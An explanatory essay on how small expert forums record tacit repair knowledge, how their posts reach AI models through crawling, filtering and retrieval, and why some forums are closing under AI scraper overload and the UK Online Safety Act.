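# The loss of small expert forums and what it means for AI

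## How small expert forums record practical knowledge and how AI models come to use it

A specialist forum is a public website where people with a narrow shared interest post questions, answers and project reports in lasting threads. Each thread is a titled conversation that newcomers can add to years after it began. The form is older than the web. Usenet, a network of text-only discussion groups, dates to the late 1970s. Tedium's *What We Lost When We Quit Using Crappy Old Web Forums* (2026) reports that Ari Luotonen of the physics laboratory CERN wrote what was probably the first web forum software in a few days in June 1994.

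Almost any subject has a forum. *Forums Are Still Alive, Active, And A Treasure Trove Of Information* (Person, 2024) lists boards for owners of combine harvesters, miniature horses and pigeons. Person says Audiokarma, a board about old loudspeakers, has information that exists nowhere else. Person is an enthusiast and did not test this claim, but people who work with forum text as data hold a similar view. *Testimole-Conversational* (Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti, 2026) contains about 30 billion words of Italian forum and Usenet discussion from 1996 to 2024. The researchers say the posts are often highly technical, hard to find elsewhere and based on the writers' own hobbies or jobs, but also contain a fair amount of error and misinformation.

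Many of these sites are now going offline, closing to outsiders or falling silent, though Person thinks the decline is overstated and that forums shrank less than the rest of the internet grew. The change matters for AI because large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, learn partly from forum posts. These posts are part of a model's training data, the text and other material that its developer feeds it before release.

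### A thread from start to finish

In a useful repair thread, somebody usually describes a problem, others guess, a person who has done the job corrects the guesses, and the owner reports whether the fix held. Real threads are messier, as in one from the Home Model Engine Machinist Forum, a board for people who build small working engines.

The thread *Lathe alignment problem* is about one owner's lathe that cut every shaft too thick at the headstock end, at first by 0.012 inch over 2 inches. A lathe spins a metal bar against a cutting tool, and the headstock is the end that grips and drives the bar. If the headstock does not line up with the path of the tool, the bar comes out tapered. New springs seemed to help, but then progress stopped. One member replied that 0.002 inch in 2 inches was still a lot, and that even ruined bearings would not explain why moving the headstock failed to change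 the taper. Another suspected a very simple cause and had gone back to the writings of George Thomas, an author on model engineering, to find it.

The owner eventually returned to close the thread and help anyone with the same fault. Until then, the owner had only shifted the block that adjusts the headstock. This time they loosened all the bolts, took the block off and found that the headstock swings on a pivot pin underneath its middle, where it is hard to see. The factory repair manual had not helped because it was missing the relevant page, which the owner had not realized. A friend of a relative found a second copy, which had the same stains and was missing the same page.

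The factory very likely drew the pivot pin on the manual's lost page. But no manual would record that the copies in circulation lack a page, that new springs reduce the taper without curing it, or that a person can keep shifting the adjustment block indefinitely without fixing the problem. Knowing about these failures saves the next owner time, though the evidence is still one person's account of one machine.

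A thread on another board, *emco maxicut lathe alignment*, is a better example of how someone who has done the job many times writes. In it, a repairer describes a lathe that three other local machinists and repairmen had failed to fix. The headstock sat 0.011 inch too low because a shim, a thin packing piece, was missing. The repairer put 0.010 inch of plastic under its four corners, which brought the two ends of the machine to within 0.001 inch of the same height. A test cut over 3 inches still came out 0.004 inch too thick at the left, where the tool carriage ran into a worn stretch of the bed. A second shim, 0.008 inch thick and under just one front corner, reduced the error to 0.0002 inch. The repairer adds that plastic has no place in a proper rebuild, and that the customer should buy a new lathe if they ever need to make long shafts. The post covers a missing part, a worn bed and how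 good a repair is worth doing on such a machine, whereas a manual describes a machine with all its parts and no wear.

### Tacit knowledge, and how much of it a thread holds

This kind of know-how is called tacit knowledge. People gain it by doing, and can use it but have not fully put it into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall steers along a curve into the fall. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it does not help anyone to ride.

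The sociologist Harry Collins found evidence for tacit knowledge in the 1970s by following laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what prevents it from being written down. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but has not been, perhaps because nobody asked or because the holder does not realise that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person can acquire it only by living or working in one.

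Threads are very good at recording relational tacit knowledge, because a stranger's question prompts an expert to explain things they would never have thought to write down, such as which corner to shim. Threads record collective tacit knowledge only in part. The remark about plastic shims conveys a standard of the trade, but a reader needs some feel for the trade to know when the exception applies. Most somatic knowledge goes unrecorded. The repairer can report a reading of 0.0002 inch but cannot pass on the touch needed to get a true reading from the instrument, or the sense of how tight a bolt can be before it distorts the casting. A complete archive of every repair forum would therefore hold only part of what the repairers know, though it would include much of what can be put into words.

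### The long tail

Such knowledge also appears in few places. It belongs to the long tail, the very many subjects that each have few documents and few experts. Websites are distributed in a similar way. In a sample of web text, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a single definition of long-tail knowledge. The survey starts from how rarely something appears in text, then sorts the rare material into linguistic, cultural, domain-specific and temporal kinds. The domain-specific kind includes procedural and tacit know-how, such as diagnostic routines and sparsely documented technical practices. The survey covers rare knowledge because models answer less reliably about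 things that few documents mention. Rarity in this sense depends more on the question than on the topic. Lathes are a common subject, with textbooks and videos, but the pivot pin under one lathe model's headstock may be discussed in only one forum thread.

### How a post reaches a model

The owner's closing post can reach a model through training or retrieval. Training starts with a scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk. Scraper traffic has grown heavy enough to overload some small forums. AI developers run their own scrapers and also use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month.

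Common Crawl cannot fetch everything, so it prioritizes sites mainly by harmonic centrality, a score for how closely the rest of the web links to a site. The score is the sum, over every other site, of 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path from there. A small forum that few sites link to will tend to score low. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, tested whether this method leads the crawler to good material. Across 5.65 million sites in an early 2024 crawl, the correlation between how fully the crawler had covered a site and how many of its pages a quality filter would keep was -0.08, close to zero. Ostendorff, who works at the foundation that runs Common Crawl, estimates that the crawler knew the addresses of 58 million good pages it did not fetch, assuming that unfetched pages resemble the fetched ones from the same site. The shortfall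 leans toward news publishers and scholarly repositories, so the estimate is not a count of missing forum threads.

A scraper built for forums can be far more thorough. Forum software numbers its threads, so Rinaldi and colleagues used scripts that requested thread 0, then thread 1, and so on up to the newest, fetching every page of long threads.

Filtering then removes most of the text the crawler collected. Wettig and colleagues began with 1.64 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, and had 200 billion left after applying rules against junk pages and deleting duplicates. They then used a small model to label every page by topic and format, which gave one of the few recent measurements of how much forum text there is in cleaned web data. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the tokens, and question-and-answer forums another 0.8%.

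The 8.3% is a high upper limit for specialist forums because it also includes Reddit and the comments under news articles and blogs. The researchers merged comment sections with forums because the labelling model could not reliably tell them apart. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, found a similar share in a large English web collection, with about 314 billion tokens of discussion-forum text, or roughly 11% of the total for their nine main types of text. That percentage is approximate because pages in the collection can carry several labels or none.

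Developers usually go on to apply a quality filter, a program that scores each page and keeps the best. The choice of filter changes the forum share a great deal, as these figures from Wettig and colleagues show:

| Share of tokens | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
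| Home and hobby topics, any format | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

FineWeb-Edu scores pages by imitating a larger model's ratings of how educational they are, and it halves the share of forum talk. DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference set, which includes answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. This probably explains why it raises the share of forum talk. Both filters cut home and hobby pages, which include a good deal of craft and repair writing, by about half or more. Some developers control the mixture more finely. For the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), developers sorted web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, 480 bins in all, before setting the proportions.

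Developers also have to decide what counts as one document. For question-and-answer sites, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, joins a question, its answers and all the comments into a single document, with the accepted answer first and the others in order of votes. This makes the best answer easy to find but loses the order of events, which carries much of the information in the lathe thread.

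During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of the surviving text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. The post changes those numbers slightly, with no label showing where the change came from. Whether forum text helps depends on what one measures. Myntti and colleagues trained small models of 1.71 billion parameters on different types of text. Average scores fell when they replaced some of the instructions, descriptions and opinion pieces in their better combinations with forum discussion. Their tests covered sentence completion, common sense, school science and general knowledge. A developer who tunes data to such tests has a reason to trim forum text, and would not see from the scores that the model had lost the detail about the pivot pin.

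Retrieval fetches documents when a question is asked, so that a model can answer from them without having been trained on them. *DoTA-RAG* (2025) describes a system with an index of 15 million web pages. Software converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and files it under one of 24 topics. When a question comes in, a model predicts which topics are relevant, the system searches the top two, and the answering model reads the results. One good thread is enough for retrieval, whereas training would need many. But the thread has to be in the index, and the system has to search the right topic. A question about lathes, for example, could belong under hobbies or industry.

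### Three kinds of loss

Because posts travel by these separate routes, "the forum is gone" can mean quite different things.

Destroyed text is text with no remaining public copy. Rinaldi and colleagues think many boards have vanished for good, along with all their messages, and say the number is hard or impossible to estimate. A developer who scraped a forum before it closed still has the posts and can train on them, even though readers and retrieval systems can no longer find them.

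Unreachable text still exists, but a given reader or program cannot get to it. The forum may be gated, meaning people must log in, be invited or pay to read it. A crawler that reaches a login page collects only an incomplete page. Wettig and colleagues have a category for such pages, which make up 0.9% of their tokens. Members can read what a crawler cannot, and a company can sometimes buy access.

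Some practical knowledge is lost because nobody writes it down. Aeon's *Holes in the web* describes how Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives traditional building methods in India, missed the chance to learn how to make a certain limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew the method had died. Forums lose knowledge in a similar way when someone solves a problem alone or in a private chat and never starts a thread. This loss is harder to notice, since it leaves no broken link to count, and no archive or contract can recover what was never posted.

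### Two meanings of "grounded"

AI developers call an answer grounded when it rests on a source the system can show, usually a page it has just retrieved. An answer can also be grounded in human experience, meaning that it can be traced to someone who did the thing described and saw what happened. An answer can easily be grounded in one sense but not the other. A model may draw on its training data to repeat what a repairer learned at the bench, without citing a source. It may also cite a tidy web page whose author, human or machine, has never used a lathe.

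Even an answer that meets both conditions can mislead. A system that retrieved only the middle of the lathe thread could accurately cite an owner who fitted new springs and saw the taper shrink, but it would miss the pivot pin, which is mentioned only in the last post.

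## EN World and other forums overloaded by scrapers

EN World, a 26-year-old news site and forum about tabletop roleplaying games, was often down in September and October 2026. Its owner, Russ Morrissey, blamed scrapers collecting text for AI.

Girdwood (2026), in *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots*, reported Morrissey's first public warning on September 22. Codega (2026), in *EN World remains calm amidst a plague of AI bot swarms*, gives a fuller account from Morrissey. The server went down at about 9 a.m. British time one day, when most American members were asleep. Morrissey expected to find a couple of hundred registered users and a few thousand guests, but found 18 humans and 90,000 bots. He doubted that the 18 "were seeing much". By early October the number of bots had reached 150,000, and one night it came close to 200,000.

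The site shut down on October 5 and was back by the next morning. On the morning of October 8 only logged-in readers could use it, and later that day Morrissey reopened it to everyone. He said bots had been visiting for months, perhaps a year, but until then the server could handle them. He did not know why their traffic had jumped.

The 90,000 figure is probably a count of sessions, and the number of separate programs may have been far smaller. Forum software usually counts visitors by session or internet address over the past several minutes, so one scraper that keeps changing its address can look like thousands of visitors. If the 18 humans were the logged-in users, some of the 90,000 were people browsing as guests. Even so, nobody could read EN World's threads for some hours, and people without an account could not read them for part of a day, though no text was permanently lost.

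### Why forum pages cost so much to serve

A static web page is a finished file that a server can send with very little work. Forum software usually has to assemble a thread each time somebody opens it. It checks in a database whether the visitor has logged in and what they may see, then fetches the posts and each poster's name and signature. Meanwhile the request takes up processor time and holds one of a limited number of database connections. Once every connection is busy, other visitors wait and eventually get an error message.

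The number of connections in use is the rate of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. If each of 90,000 visitors opened one page a minute, the server would have to build 1,500 pages a second. At a tenth of a second per page, that would keep 150 connections busy. MySQL, a database program that many forums use, accepts 151 connections at once by default. Morrissey gave neither a request rate nor a page time, so this is only an illustration, but many visitors can use up a server's connections even if each one opens few pages.

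Site owners normally reduce server load by caching, which means keeping a finished copy of a page for the next visitor. This works well for human readers, who mostly read the same few new threads. A scraper copying the whole archive opens each old thread once, and the cache probably has no copy because nobody has visited the thread recently.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, measured this effect in 2025. Bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, the requests that its central data centers had to answer because its caches could not. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was also affected. According to heise online's *Technical measures against the onslaught of AI crawlers*, requests from ChatGPT to the IETF's document site rose by 4,000% within a year. The site had been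 running on a single server, and the IETF had to move it to a content network, a company's worldwide set of machines that hold copies of pages and filter traffic. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) puts the surge in automated traffic at 300% for 2026. These percentages measure different things and can't be combined into one trend, but they all suggest that bots are putting a heavy load on websites.

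EN World had less room to adapt because Morrissey owns a dedicated server in a shared data center. He told Codega that this kept his fees from rising but also meant he could not draw on other machines when he ran short of database connections and processing power. Girdwood, who runs a similar site, describes immediate financial damage from hosting charges and emergency security subscriptions. The difference probably comes down to the hosting contract, because heavy traffic raises the bill for an owner who rents capacity by use but causes outages on a fixed machine.

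### Two smaller forums that closed

Fournier-Viger (2025), in *Unusual Web traffic and end of the forum*, explains why he closed his forum about data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of data, after a surge in traffic. In early March 2025 his websites, which shared a hosting account with the forum, began to return error messages. After more trouble on the morning of April 7, he downloaded the server's logs. Requests had risen from about 3 million a month in 2024 to about 32 million in March 2025. They peaked in early April at 6 million in one day, or about 70 a second.

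More than 90% of the requests in the detailed log came from Brazil and went to different pages of the forum. Dozens had the same timestamp but came from several addresses, and the addresses the owner looked up belonged to Brazilian internet providers. He could have blocked the whole country or paid for a security service, but few people had used the forum in recent years, so he shut it down. Traffic to his sites then fell sharply.

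Fournier-Viger thought the traffic most likely came from spam bots trying to log in and post advertisements, which they could not do because he approved each new member by hand. His logs fit scraping at least as well, because a spam bot needs the login page and the posting form, while a program that opens page after page of threads seems to be collecting the text. Still, he was closer to the data than anyone else, and a badly written spam bot might also open many threads while looking for places to post. The fall in traffic after the closure shows that the forum was the target, but not why.

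The readers' loss is also hard to judge. Fournier-Viger thought it was not a big issue and suggested that a Reddit or WhatsApp group might replace the board. That may be right for its last few active members, but it leaves out people who would have found an old answer through a search engine, and he did not offer them an archive in his announcement.

The forum of Mapthematics, a site about map projections (ways of drawing the round earth on a flat map), still exists, but outsiders can no longer rely on being able to read it. Bots had been so active that its administrator, daan, could not post, so at first he took the forum offline for a day or a weekend at a time to discourage them. In the thread *Forum reduced availability*, Milo and Atarimaster argue about what to do instead. The thread is undated, but it mentions macOS Tahoe, an Apple operating system from the second half of 2025, which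 gives a rough idea of its age. After one shutdown without warning, a member wrote that he had worried something had happened to daan.

Then daan shut out all bots and guests. In *Forums taken private*, daan accepts that search engines will no longer index the forum, because there was no good way to tell whether Google's crawler was only indexing the pages for search or also collecting them for Gemini, Google's AI model. daan thought making the forum private was better than closing it, and planned to open it to the public from time to time.

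Almost nothing changed for members. The threads still exist, but strangers and retrieval systems can no longer reach them. Those who lose access are mostly the ones who came later or asked for permission.

### How far owners can know who is behind the traffic

Each of these owners had good evidence of automated traffic but much weaker evidence of who was sending it. The easiest crawlers to identify are those with a distinctive user agent, a short label sent with each request. Large companies generally use one. A few days after closing his forum, Fournier-Viger found OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, among the bots on his remaining sites, along with several that serve marketing firms and one from the plagiarism checker Turnitin. But these bots have no known connection to the flood of traffic from Brazil.

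Site owners can learn less from the addresses that requests come from. In *Site connection issues*, an undated EN World thread about an earlier outage, a member traced many of the requests to cloud servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a couple to machines that appeared to have been hacked. Anyone can rent a cloud server, so a request from Google's cloud may have nothing to do with Google's AI. The member also noticed that some older scrapers, which used to limit their requests, had begun to flood the site.

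On November 19, 2026, the owner of Free Republic, an American conservative politics forum, blocked everyone who had not logged in. Robinson (2026), in *Hornets Jamming Us Up*, suspects that people rent out their home connections to AI trainers, who use thousands of them at once to collect posts, but says he does not know who is doing it. Rented home connections would explain why the addresses in such swarms belong to ordinary internet providers, as they did in Brazil, but a spammer, a price-comparison firm or a reseller with many customers could equally be using them.

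In January 2025, Collett told players of the online game BattleMaster in *Wiki Offline* that bots were scraping its wiki to train language models, and took the wiki down until better protection was ready. The notice gives no evidence that the scraping was for this purpose. On a forum about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules, I6_I6, TheWayOfTheCon and b-engine (2026) discuss in *the bots are back* a surge of bots in March 2026 that some members had taken for real people.

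AI is probably behind much of the growth, since demand for human-written text has risen, the swarms target content pages, and the timing fits. At the IETF the requests came from ChatGPT itself, which is much stronger evidence than the timing. Nobody has established which companies end up with the posts from EN World, Mapthematics or the data mining board. Girdwood points out that AI coding tools have made scrapers easy to build, so some of the load may come from hobbyists rather than AI companies.

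This uncertainty has practical consequences, because most of the polite remedies depend on knowing who the visitor is.

### What the defenses cost

An owner's first move is usually to block the addresses that send the most requests. Morrissey tried this, and the bots kept switching to new ones. *aipref update*, an undated technical post about the IETF's work on AI crawling, argues that even a malicious crawler would struggle to use its addresses for long before sites blocked them. That is true of a company with a fixed block of addresses, but bots on home connections can discard an address after a few requests. Blocking all of Brazil would have stopped most of the traffic to the data mining forum, but it would also have shut out every reader there.

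Fournier-Viger added a rule that refuses six named bots, including GPTBot. Such rules take little effort to add, but they don't stop scrapers that present themselves as ordinary browsers.

Owners can also use robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website that lists the paths crawlers should leave alone, but crawlers can ignore it. An EN World member called it an honor system and thought AI companies had no interest in following it. *aipref update*, by contrast, says that most crawlers do obey the file, because an AI company that ignored it would damage its reputation and annoy its competitors, who might be blocked as a result. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, reports that 15% of AI fetchers in Europe ignored it. Both views could be right about different crawlers, since reputation restrains companies that identify their crawlers but has little effect on operators nobody can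 trace.

IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 50.9% of 509 sites blocked no AI crawlers by name in the file, and 24.2% blocked 21 or more. Keeping a list of blocked crawlers current is tedious because new ones appear all the time and the owner has to learn of each one.

Anubis, a free browser challenge, makes a visitor's browser do a small calculation before the page loads. A reader hardly notices this, but a scraper that keeps arriving as a new visitor has to repeat the calculation each time. On the Mapthematics forum, Atarimaster recommended Anubis after hearing from another board's administrator that it had cut the load from AI bots by 90%. Milo objected that such challenges lock out people with unusual browsers, and that scrapers would soon learn to act like ordinary browsers. Atarimaster replied that scrapers could solve the puzzles, but that doing so might not be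 worth the computing time.

The 90% figure is one administrator's estimate, given secondhand, and covers a period before scrapers had much reason to adapt. The known harm was that one reader on a Mac sometimes had to send a post two or three times. The challenge can also block search engines and archives, whose crawlers may not run the calculation, unless the administrator makes exceptions for them.

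Content networks leave less work to the owner. Cloudflare, the best known, filters out suspicious programs and slows clusters of addresses before they reach the forum's server. Its cached copies help less with old threads, for the reason given above, so a forum benefits mainly from the filtering. Readers then depend on another company, and an outage there can take a forum offline even if its own server is working, as happened to many sites when Cloudflare failed in November 2025. Combining defenses can also cause problems. After Fournier-Viger turned Cloudflare back on for his main site, a commenter wondered whether it might cache a refusal meant for a bot and show it to human visitors.

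A login wall is the simplest barrier for an overloaded server, and the hardest on outsiders. Morrissey called it "better than nothing" and expected bots to get through it eventually by registering. Search engines can't index what is behind the wall, so new members become harder to find, and a forum that few new people join slowly runs out of questions. Free Republic dropped its wall the day it went up. Larger sites can be stricter. *Reddit Will Force Users To Log In As Google AI Cannibalizes Search* (Velasco, 2026) reports that Reddit will require a login to read its communities. Fear of scraping also leads sites to restrict the archives that might have kept a copy. Bode, Masnick and Moody of the news site Techdirt report that about 340 American local news outlets now limit the Internet Archive's access.

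Morrissey's most effective measure was to switch EN World off for a while, which stopped the scraping along with all other use of the site. He hoped the bots might lose interest, but said that closing the site defeated the purpose of having one. At Mapthematics, daan found that shutdowns deterred the bots "for quite a while", but they later came back.

### The dispute over crawling rules

No owner can solve this alone, so much of the argument has moved to the IETF, where two working groups are drafting rules. AI Preferences is defining a standard way for a website to state how others may use its content, and Web Bot Auth is working out how a bot can prove who runs it.

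The AI Preferences group has struggled to agree on terms. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated record of a March meeting, reports that a final call for comments on the drafts ended without consensus, after which the editors removed the disputed terms for search and AI output. Some participants worried that search engines could make consent to AI training a condition of appearing in results. Others pointed out that search engines now use AI throughout, so a site cannot easily allow search but refuse AI. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) record three more days of argument in April over the meanings of "training", "search" and "use".

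While the group argued, others created their own signals. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes one from Cloudflare, with separate options for training, AI input and search, and a rival one from a group of mainly American publishers. Keller's *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) surveys the competing vocabularies that resulted.

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a single opt-out from training. Kelley, who works at Anthropic, describes the mechanism in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. An ordinary robots.txt entry begins with a crawler's name and then lists the paths it should avoid. The opt-out replaces the name with a word for a purpose, so one entry covers every participating crawler, including those the site owner has never heard of. Existing crawlers can already parse the entry because the file's grammar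 stays the same.

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks the signal may become the standard in practice because the four companies plan to support it by 2027, although Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF. She mainly criticizes the lack of a matching option for search. Google and Microsoft account for nearly all web search, and could have let sites allow search and refuse training in the same few lines. She also notes that the industry's attention has moved from training to what models read when they answer a question. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will also apply the signal to pages that Gemini retrieves for its answers, while OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes a voluntary commitment about training, in addition to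 the company's existing controls.

The opt-out would have done little for EN World. *aipref update* stresses that a preference governs what a company does with a page once it has it, not whether the company fetches it. Owners also cannot check compliance, because a model's output rarely reveals what it was trained on. The opt-out could help indirectly if companies that now send separate crawlers for search, training and retrieval fetched each page once and sorted the uses afterwards. This would reduce the load from companies that take part, but not from the anonymous swarms.

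Some people object to the whole approach. Copyright Alliance's *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don't Work* gives the rights holders' view that copyright has always required users to ask first, and that opt-outs reverse this for the benefit of AI companies. Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects from the other side in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*. She grants that AI bots can knock sites offline and that some sites cannot afford better equipment. But she fears that courts in some countries could treat the preferences as binding, giving owners a veto over research, archiving and tools for disabled readers.

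The EFF is more worried about Web Bot Auth. Under the proposed design, a bot digitally signs each request, and the site checks the signature against a public record of the signer's identity. An overloaded forum could let in a search engine it recognizes and block or slow all unsigned requests. The EFF supports the goal of protecting sites from aggressive bots, but it warns that sites could use the same check to shut out competitors, dissidents and anyone who has not paid, and that archivists and small startups could not afford to get approved. Critics made a similar case in slides for an IETF meeting, which listed pairs of likely opponents such as Walmart and Amazon, or governments and watchdogs.

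The EFF's case is strong for large platforms, which have rivals to exclude and access to sell. It is weaker for a hobby forum, which has only bots to exclude but may end up excluding everyone if it can't tell visitors apart, as Mapthematics already has. A login wall is more likely to keep out casual readers and the Internet Archive than a list of approved bots, as long as the owner puts the archive on the list. Small owners often won't, and would probably use whatever list their content delivery network supplies, so a few companies could end up choosing which bots can read thousands of forums.

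The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a draft from July 2026, looks for a way between these positions. A bot would show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which bot it is, so a site could limit heavy users but not single out a particular critic or rival. That would suit EN World, whose problem is the volume of bot traffic, but not daan, who needed to know what Google would do with the pages. A British regulator's ruling of June 2026 is more useful for that. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that the ruling makes Google give publishers a say over the use of their work in AI search features. Google said it would offer the setting worldwide, but it has nine months to make the changes, and publishers doubt how much the setting will protect them.

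## London Fixed Gear and Single Speed and the UK Online Safety Act

Some owners close a forum because of legal risk rather than server load. London Fixed Gear and Single Speed (LFGSS) is a forum for cyclists, many of whom ride bikes with one gear and pedals that turn whenever the back wheel does. In December 2024 its owner announced that LFGSS and about 300 other communities would go offline for good the following March. The owner blamed the Online Safety Act, a 2023 British law that requires people who run websites to reduce the harm their users can do to each other.

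### What the Act requires of a small forum

The Act covers any site where people can read what other users post, regardless of its size or whether volunteers or a company run it. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) cites a government estimate that the Act would apply to 25,000 providers in the UK, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. The Act also covers foreign sites that have a significant number of British users.

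Sites where users can only comment on what the site publishes are exempt. Forums are not, and Open Rights Group's *Save our Sites* argues that most blogs probably aren't either, because their readers also reply to each other.

An owner must first write a risk assessment. According to Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK's Online Safety Act #1*, it has to cover 17 categories of priority illegal content, including terrorism and the proceeds of crime, plus a general category for other illegal material. Owners had to finish it by March 16, 2025, and sites that children were likely to use needed a second assessment by July 24.

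The owner then has to take measures that suit the risks. The administrator of The Philosophy Forum, a discussion board online since 2015, explains in *Keeping an Independent Discussion Forum Alive Under the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) that in practice this meant written rules, a minimum age, a button for reporting posts, a documented procedure for moderators, prompt removal of illegal material and openness about decisions. Well-run forums already did much of this, so most of the new work was writing it down.

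Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A forum that earns nothing therefore faces the same maximum fine as a company with revenue of £180 million.

Owners disagreed about how much work compliance took. Gilbert (2025), in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?*, went through the process as a forum owner would. He found confusing terms, links that led in circles, 84 pages of guidance on risk assessment and a 33-page template for keeping records. He sympathized with volunteers who thought it was too much. But in *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, a thread among forum administrators, one owner said the risk assessment took about 15 minutes. It probably takes much less time for someone who already knows which pages matter than for someone who feels they have to read everything.

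### What happened to the cycling forum and its 300 neighbors

LFGSS ran on Microcosm, a forum platform that one person, known online as dee, had written and ran at a loss. Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum* reprints much of the closure announcement of December 16, 2024. Microcosm's sites had about 275,000 monthly users between them, and LFGSS alone had more than 50,000 at its peak. Donations came to a few hundred pounds a month, a little less than the running costs, while dee expected legal compliance to cost tens of thousands. In *this morning I've made the choice to close 300 forum sites*, dee set March 16, 2025, the last day before enforcement of the Act began, as the date for deleting the servers.

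Money was only part of the reason dee planned to close the forums. *Lfgss shutting down 16th March 2025* describes dee's 28 years of moderating forums, during which angry members sent death threats and fake copyright notices, stalked dee and tried to have a site's web address revoked. The Act would give such people another way to attack dee, who thought that even paying lawyers to make the forums compliant would not remove the danger.

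LFGSS survived. By February 2025 there was talk of its members taking it over and doing the risk assessment themselves, and in September Gilbert found it back online after a temporary closure. Later accounts often describe it as having shut down, including Linklaters' review of 2025 and the Philosophy Forum administrator's 2026 article.

The other communities seem to have done worse, though the evidence is thin. In *Bike Radar forum refugees*, a thread on another cycling forum, a member summarizes a BBC Radio 4 interview in which the host said most of the other sites had closed, apart from the French ones. At least one community, a support board for people who program microcontrollers, planned to export its posts and move to the code-hosting site GitHub. It is unclear how many others did the same. Each would have needed a volunteer with the time and skill to move it within three months.

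### Sites that closed, reopened or turned British visitors away

HEXUS, a British computer hardware site, still ran its forums years after it had stopped publishing news and reviews. Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a list kept by volunteers who save copies of dying websites, records that HEXUS announced on January 29, 2025 that it would delete its data on March 1, keeping only the comments on its news and reviews, without usernames. The Act's exemption is meant to cover comments of this kind, which may be why HEXUS planned to keep them.

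According to *Online Safety Act*, a campaigners' list of shutdowns and blocks, the HEXUS forums had about 310,000 registered users and closed on the planned day. Some members moved to a forum outside the UK. The owners had announced that they would delete the threads, which went back about 24 years, and they probably did, since the site closed on schedule.

GamingOnLinux, a site about gaming on Linux, closed its forum on December 18, 2024, two days after dee's announcement. Its owner, Dawe, soon restored the old threads as a read-only archive at readers' request. In January 2026 he reopened the forum to new posts, with all its earlier content. In *Welcome back to the GamingOnLinux Forum*, Dawe (2026) says he closed it to protect the rest of the site from huge fines, after facing hundreds of pages of rules. He has since improved the tools for reporting and moderating posts, and now holds posts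 with links or images for approval. He also expects any action by Ofcom to be proportionate to the site's size.

The year-long closure still did some damage. One member spent a lot of time trying and failing to contact people who disappeared when the forum closed. Their old posts are still there, but nobody can ask them follow-up questions.

The Hamster Forum closed on two days' notice in March 2025, leaving its care guides online. It returned about two months later with its old threads apparently intact.

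Other owners kept their sites running but blocked visitors from the UK. Archive Team lists announcements from Haiku, a small free operating system, and Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers. Melon Farmers' *Websites censored by Ofcom*, a list from an anti-censorship campaign, includes Kandi Patterns, a site for sharing bead bracelet designs. Kandi Patterns blocked British visitors in July 2025 because some of the requirements were too expensive or complicated for such a small site. In *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, the owner of an anime forum with 165,930 registered members says they blocked the UK and began handing the forum over to an American.

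A block of this kind leaves the text online. British readers can get around it with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country, and the block does not affect a crawler running in the United States. A chatbot could therefore answer from a thread that is blocked for British readers.

The mildest response was to drop a feature. Forums for the Ada programming language and the chat program mIRC turned off private messages, which moderators find hard to supervise. The town website of Charlbury, in the Cotswolds, closed its debate board and kept the rest. Readers lost little practical knowledge from these changes. They lose more when a forum moves to private chat, because outsiders can no longer read the answers. Members of Dads With Kids, a forum for separated fathers, moved to the chat service Discord, as did some members of The Chaos Engine, a forum for game developers.

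### How many forums closed

Techdirt wrote of 300 communities closing. A Telegraph headline in March 2025, which Belshaw reproduced in *Dozens of small internet forums have blocked British users or shut down*, put the number in the dozens. Six months later, Gilbert used a figure of 22 forums, taken from a list kept by the technology lawyer Neil Brown, to argue that media coverage had exaggerated the problem.

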